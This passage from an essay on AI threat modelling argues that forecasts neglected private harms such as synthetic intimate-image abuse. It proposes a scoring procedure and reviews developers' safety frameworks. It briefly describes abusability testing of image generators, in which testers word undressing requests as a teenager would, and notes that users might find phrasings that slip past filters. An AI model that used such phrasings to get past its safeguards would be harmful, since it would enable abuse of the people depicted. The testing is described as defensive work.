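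### A narrower claim

The pattern does not hold for all AI harms. Forecasters put voice-clone fraud and cyberattacks near the top of their lists, and both have occurred.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim that early forecasts about crime and security tended to omit, or rank low, serious harms that reach people one at a time, in private, and don't involve theft. Synthetic intimate-image abuse and harm from companion chatbots both match this description. The claim does not apply to forecasters in general, because people who studied sexual privacy or how humans treat chatbots saw these dangers early.

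The claim still rests mainly on two cases that drew attention partly because they were surprising. It needs to be tested on a harm whose outcome nobody yet knows, and AI-assisted stalking would be a good choice. If surveys of victims show that AI has made stalking much more common, the London participants underrated another private harm. If the surveys show little change, the participants were right to rank it low, and the claim would be weaker.

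## How threat modelling can correct for salience

Early forecasts about crime and security tended to leave out harms that reach people one at a time and in private. Warning forecasters about vivid examples probably won't fix this, since similar warnings did not help participants in the experiments of the 1970s. A better procedure would change which evidence assessors see first, whom they consult and how they turn their opinions into a ranking. Nobody seems to have tested such a procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its parts ranges from fairly good to almost none.

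### Start from surveys and helplines

A team that builds its threat model from news stories will tend to focus on the harms that its chosen outlets cover most. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles on AI from six countries and used a language model to classify the negative effects described in them. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. Across the sample, outlets paid less attention to harms that arise from how people interact with AI, so a team that started from these articles could easily have missed the harms of companion chatbots.

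Victim surveys are a better guide to how common a harm is, and helpline staff can add who did it, what tool they used and what the victim needed. Figures from these sources still need careful reading. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a survey in which 85% of American domestic violence shelters had worked with survivors who had been stalked using GPS. A shelter with one such client counts as much as a shelter with hundreds, so the figure shows that the abuse is widespread but not how many people suffer it.

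There is some indirect evidence that starting from data helps. Ajder and colleagues began by counting deepfake videos, which helped them foresee the spread of nudify apps. But the count did not determine how they ranked that harm, and they still gave politics more pages than pornography.

News stories are still useful for finding new harms. Journalists and social media users uncovered the South Korean chat rooms before any survey did, and Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists can report harms that companies would prefer to keep quiet. It is sensible for threat modellers to use news stories to add threats to their list, but not to rank them.

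### Attackers who know the victim

Security researchers usually imagine the attacker as a stranger. Levy and Schneier describe a review of 40 academic studies of smart-home security, which together covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) reports that the one study that did discuss partner violence played down the risk and left potential victims to protect themselves.

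Attackers who know their victims can do things that strangers can't. A partner can read a security code off a locked phone, and one woman opened her husband's phone by putting his finger on the fingerprint reader while he slept. A parent may have legal authority over a child's accounts. An ex-boyfriend knows which pictures would hurt most and who to send them to.

Slupska and Tanczer adapted a standard method of threat modelling to abuse by intimate partners. It consists of four questions: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job? They tried it on an imaginary smart lock that people open with a phone. Whoever installs the lock becomes its "Owner", who can see when everyone comes and goes and can remove other users. If a controlling man installs it, he can track his partner's movements and shut her out of her home without hacking anything.

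*Threat Me Right* (2025) notes that many security methods miss this kind of abuse because the attacker may use the product as its designers intended. For example, a boy who asks an image generator to change a classmate's outfit is using an ordinary feature.

Slupska and Tanczer suggest 19 changes to the lock, including equal rights for everyone in the household and an alert whenever somebody checks the entry log. They warn that some changes could help abusers as well as victims, and that removing an abuser's access can provoke violence. Their work is good evidence that the method finds neglected threats, but they did not test whether the changes reduce abuse.

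For deepfakes, a team could list six relationships the attacker might have to the victim (partner or ex-partner, relative, classmate, colleague, customer and stranger) and three levels of victim prominence (private, locally known and famous). The usual political deepfake, in which a stranger attacks a famous person, is only one of the 18 combinations. Prominence matters because women in politics face abuse that private women do not, but relationship matters for them too, since a member of parliament could be targeted by a vindictive ex-husband.

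### What an attack costs the attacker

Assessors often assume that someone will carry out any attack a tool makes possible. To correct for this, they can write down how much money, time and skill the attacker would need, what punishment he would risk, what he would gain, and whether he could get the same result with less money, effort or risk. This kind of reasoning led Hwang to doubt in 2020 that propagandists would rush to use deepfakes. The rise and fall in requests to Grok suggests that abusers respond to how easy a tool is to use.

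The method works less well when the attacker acts out of jealousy or boredom. Levy and Schneier mention that Schneier, as a child, once opened a padlock at home by trying its combinations. Trying all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock, at two seconds each, would take about five and a half hours. That is too long for a burglar but not for a bored child. A threat model therefore has to weigh the time an attack takes by how much the attacker values his own time, which for an obsessive ex-partner may be close to zero.

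### Scoring before discussion

A frightening scenario can affect every judgement about it. An assessor who can vividly picture a stolen election may rate it as more likely as well as more harmful. To limit this, assessors can score four things separately:

- likelihood: how many cases to expect in a year
- severity: how badly each case hurts each victim
- reach: how many people each case harms
- reversibility: how far anyone can undo the harm.

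Each assessor should write down all four scores before anyone speaks, so that a confident colleague cannot sway the rest. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, and everyone scores again.

Evidence for separate scoring comes from job selection. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, before forming an overall opinion. The combined ratings predicted recruits' later performance much better than the army's earlier interviews, which relied on general impressions. The interviewers' overall opinions, formed after the ratings, predicted performance about as well as the combined ratings. A threat-modelling team can therefore make an overall judgement after the separate scoring, though it will learn much more slowly than an army whether its judgements were right.

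Collins and Ebrahimi proposed a simpler scheme for deepfakes in 2021. They divide harms into those to individuals, organisations and society, and compare them by severity, scale and the target's resilience. Harms to individuals rank high because the damage can last and many people lack the resources to recover. Companies vary, but many can adapt existing fraud-prevention teams. Collins and Ebrahimi saw an initial case for concentrating on individuals and society.

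Resilience is a useful addition because counting only the money lost would make companies look like the main victims. But the scheme has no separate score for likelihood, so an assessor could still rank a catastrophe first without considering how likely it is. Collins and Ebrahimi offered the scheme as a starting point and did not test it.

Who does the scoring also matters. Slupska and Tanczer observe that specialists in Windows tend to find threats to Windows, and they recommend working with organisations that support abuse victims. For an image generator, the panel could include a helpline worker, a teacher, an adult survivor and someone who has run an election. No study seems to show how much such a panel improves a threat model. Changing the mix of men and women would probably shift the scores only slightly, because men's and women's harm ratings differed little in Eaton and colleagues'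 experiment. The panel's main benefit would be its knowledge of attacks that the engineers had not considered.

Survivors should not have to do this work for free or describe their own abuse. In the talk *Security Through Care*, Slupska (2021) warned that self-defence guides can create "safety work" for people who already have too much to deal with. A badly run panel could create the same burden.

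### Testing products and forecasts

A written threat model can still be wrong about what the product will do, so the product needs testing too. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2025), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, call examining smart devices for potential abuse an "abusability" analysis. Testers of an image generator could upload photos of adults who do not exist and request underwear, wet clothes or a "medical" view in the words a teenager would use. The Tech Transparency Project tested phone apps similarly, so a company with more staff and full access to its own model has little excuse not to.

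Even if all 300 test attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a million attempts a month by users would produce 10,000 pictures. Testers therefore need to make many attempts and repeat them after every update. Testing for sexual images of children is harder because making them is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised testers run such tests.

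The company should also record what it expects to happen. A standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters in 2019 had estimated how likely it was that, by the end of 2024, a national survey would find that at least 2% of American teenagers knew of a fake nude of themselves. Thorn's 2024 survey found that 6% did, so a forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09 and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81.

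In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2011, brief training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and people who did well one year tended to do well the next. Most of the tournament questions had answers within a year or so, whereas threat forecasts often cover five years or more and are harder to settle. For example, if someone had forecast that a deepfake would "decide" an election, people would still disagree about whether that happened in Slovakia.

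### A register for an image generator

A threat register is a table of possible misuses with a score for each. A hypothetical company is about to release an image generator in a country with 50 million adults and 5 million teenagers. Its staff first rank five threats by intuition, from highest to lowest: a forged photo that discredits an election, a fake photo of a bombing, a pupil's fake nude of a classmate, a man's use of fake nudes to threaten his ex-partner, and an employee's forged expense receipts.

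They then work through the procedure using only invented numbers. One unit of harm is what an average pupil suffers when a fake nude first appears. The last multiplier doubles the total if the harm is hard to undo.

| Threat | Rank by impression | Cases a year | People or firms per case | Harm to each | Hard to undo | Total harm | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged photo discredits an election | 1 | 0.001 | 50 million | 0.002 | × 2 | 200 | 3 |
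| Fake photo of a bombing | 2 | 5 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | × 1 | 50 | 4 |
| Fake nude of a classmate | 3 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | × 2 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Fake nudes to threaten an ex-partner | 4 | 200 | 1 | 3 | × 2 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Forged expense receipts | 5 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.001 | × 1 | 20 | 5 |

The classmate threat rises because of its frequency. If 1.6% of teenagers become victims each year, as the American surveys roughly suggest, the country has 80,000 cases a year. The staff assume their product would account for one in 40 of them. The threat to the ex-partner rises because the helpline worker on the panel explains that men in these cases often use the pictures to stop a woman from leaving or going to court. The staff would probably have left this threat off a list based on headlines.

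The bombing story drops in the ranking because newsrooms can correct it within hours. Forged receipts are the most common but stay last because each one costs a firm little.

The staff use estimated numbers because a scale from one to five would hide most of these differences. In the table, fake nudes of classmates are 2 million times as frequent as discredited elections, but on that scale they could score at most five times as high for likelihood.

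The election threat's new rank is the least certain. If its yearly chance were 2% instead of 0.1%, its total would equal that of the classmate threat. If each adult suffered ten times as much harm, the election threat would move up to second. The staff should record these ranges next to the rank so that readers know third place is an estimate.

The table also overstates what the company can prevent, because some pupils would turn to another tool. The company might still decide to block edits that undress people in photos. Suppose users make 10 million edits a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 9,500 abusive edits and 99,900 legitimate ones, including some by clothing shops and people editing their own holiday photos. The company could block fewer legitimate edits by applying the filter only to photos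 of people and requests about clothing, but a determined user might then find wording that gets past it.

### A reserve for new threats

A procedure that relies on past victims cannot detect an attack that has never happened. A victim survey in 2016, for example, would have contained nothing about deepfakes. A register like this one also gives too little weight to rare disasters. If the staff divided their time in proportion to total harm, they would spend less than 4% of it on the election, based on a probability that was more or less a guess.

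A threat-modelling team could set aside a fixed share of its effort, perhaps a fifth, for severe threats with little or no record. No study shows what the right share is. The main advantage of fixing it in advance is that it won't grow after a frightening headline or disappear after a few quiet years. The team could spend the time on exercises, early research into ways of measuring a threat, or studying attacks that only become possible with the next model.

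The reserve needs protection from salience bias, because people could use it to fund whatever already gets the most attention. A reasonable rule would exclude work that is already well funded elsewhere. Under that rule, the reserve would not fund another detector for forged speeches, but it might fund an exercise on how a small country would handle a fake recording released the night before a vote.

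### What developers' safety frameworks cover

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies describing the risks that could delay or stop a release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

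OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserve this treatment for disasters. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers some less extreme risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has a much lower threshold than its *Preparedness Framework*. xAI's framework (2026), which took effect in June, follows similar European categories.

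| Policy | What it covers | What happens to other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Other safety measures address them |
| Google, April 2026 | Severe and some "significant" risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI | Wider responsibility practices address them |
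| OpenAI, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | The company's own framework continues alongside it |
| xAI, June 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | The company may assess other risks |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address them |

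None of the five has a category for synthetic intimate-image abuse. The criteria in OpenAI's 2025 framework help explain why. To qualify for the closest tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The abuse is clearly plausible, and testers can measure how often a model complies with a request. Victims feel the harm immediately, and copies may stay online permanently.

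Severity is less clear. The 4% rate in Thorn's late 2025 survey implies more than 800,000 victims among American teenagers. If 1% of them had suffered grave injury, the total would be over 8,000, which is within OpenAI's range. But OpenAI does not specify whether separate cases can be added together or whether psychological injury counts.

Intimate-image abuse most clearly fails the "net new" test, which excludes outcomes people could already achieve with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Services were selling fake nudes for $1 a photo in 2019. The test makes sense for working out what a more capable model adds, but it rules out many harms because they have already happened. A company could argue that putting a tool for making fake nudes inside a social network makes the abuse possible on a new scale. But that danger comes from where the company puts the tool, and thresholds for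 a model's abilities are a poor way to detect it.

These policies have treated political manipulation inconsistently. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion risks outside that framework, including by limiting political campaigning with its tools. A year later OpenAI's governance framework included election interference under harmful manipulation. But this newer framework has no tiers for the risk, and OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The policies therefore mention election interference but not intimate-image abuse, and neither harm has the detailed thresholds that apply to biological weapons.

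xAI's policies are the most awkward case. An earlier version, from xAI (2025), bears the date 31 December, when X users were already getting Grok to undress women. It covers malicious use and loss of control. The version of June 2026 does not mention sexual or intimate images either, although regulators had opened investigations months before. It does list surveys, incident databases and consultation with vulnerable groups as possible sources of information, so xAI could add the risk without inventing a new process.

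Ordinary abuse therefore mostly falls under usage policies, which prohibit certain uses by customers. These policies let a company close an account, but they don't ensure that anybody tests the product. Ashraf (2026), in *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards*, reported that xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children when Grok produced sexualised images of them.

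Companies have good reasons to keep the frameworks narrow. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it gives highest priority, and experts on biological weapons have no special skill in testing photo editors. A longer list of harms could also make the policies harder to scrutinise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) already assesses them against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. But a model could pass every test for catastrophic risk and still make a fake nude image of a pupil on request, so companies could have a separate release test for everyday abuse, with a fixed pass mark and a manager who can stop the launch.

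### Under-reporting and privacy

A register based on reports will undercount harms that victims hide. The undercount differs between harms, because a fraud victim may need to file a report to get her money back, while a girl shown in a fake nude may tell nobody. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total, including unreported cases, from the overlap between two lists. If a school service knows of 200 victims, a helpline knows of 100, and ten people are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 100 / 10, or 2,000.

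This assumes that contacting one service doesn't affect a victim's likelihood of contacting the other. If the school refers pupils to the helpline, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Someone also has to match the victims on the two lists, and many of them may have sought help on the condition that nobody else would find out.

Threat modellers need to know how the attacker knew the victim, which tool he used, how far the image spread and what helped. They rarely need names and never need the pictures. The two services could replace names with codes and let a third body count the matches between their records. They should also avoid publishing very small totals, because pupils at a school with one reported case can probably guess who it is.

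Tools meant to protect victims can also expose them. Raza recommends research on software that would detect intimate images on a person's own device, so that the images need not leave it. This is a good way to keep the images from a company, but if a controlling partner can open the phone, an alert could show him that his victim has discovered an image or is looking for help.

### Harms that are hard to count

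The procedure replaces a bias toward dramatic harms with what may be a bias toward countable ones. A slow loss of trust in genuine photographs has no obvious victims to survey. Collins and Ebrahimi warned that such a change might never affect enough people directly to trigger a response. In a careless register, this harm would get no score, and readers could easily mistake the missing score for a zero.

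When assessors can't measure a harm, they can record its size as "unknown", give a range, and check whether the top of that range would change the ranking. If it would, the next step is research into measuring the harm, which the reserve could pay for. OpenAI similarly keeps severe risks that it cannot yet measure well in research categories instead of dropping them. A comparable category for everyday harms would let assessors include the loss of trust in the register before anyone knows how to measure it.

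### Companies that release a product anyway

No threat-modelling procedure will help if a company understands the harm and profits from it. The owner of a nudify site already knows what it is for without consulting survivors. Such owners respond to losing payment services, having their sites blocked and being prosecuted, so threat modelling is more useful to the banks, app stores and regulators that can act against them.

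A mainstream company might do the analysis well and still decide that a delay would cost too much. A dated risk register would show what its managers knew, which could help a regulator or a victim's lawyer. But this gives managers a reason to keep the register vague, or to discuss the worst risks only in person. A legal duty to run specified tests and report the results to a regulator would make that harder. If the product failed a test, the company would have to fix it or release it with the failure on file.
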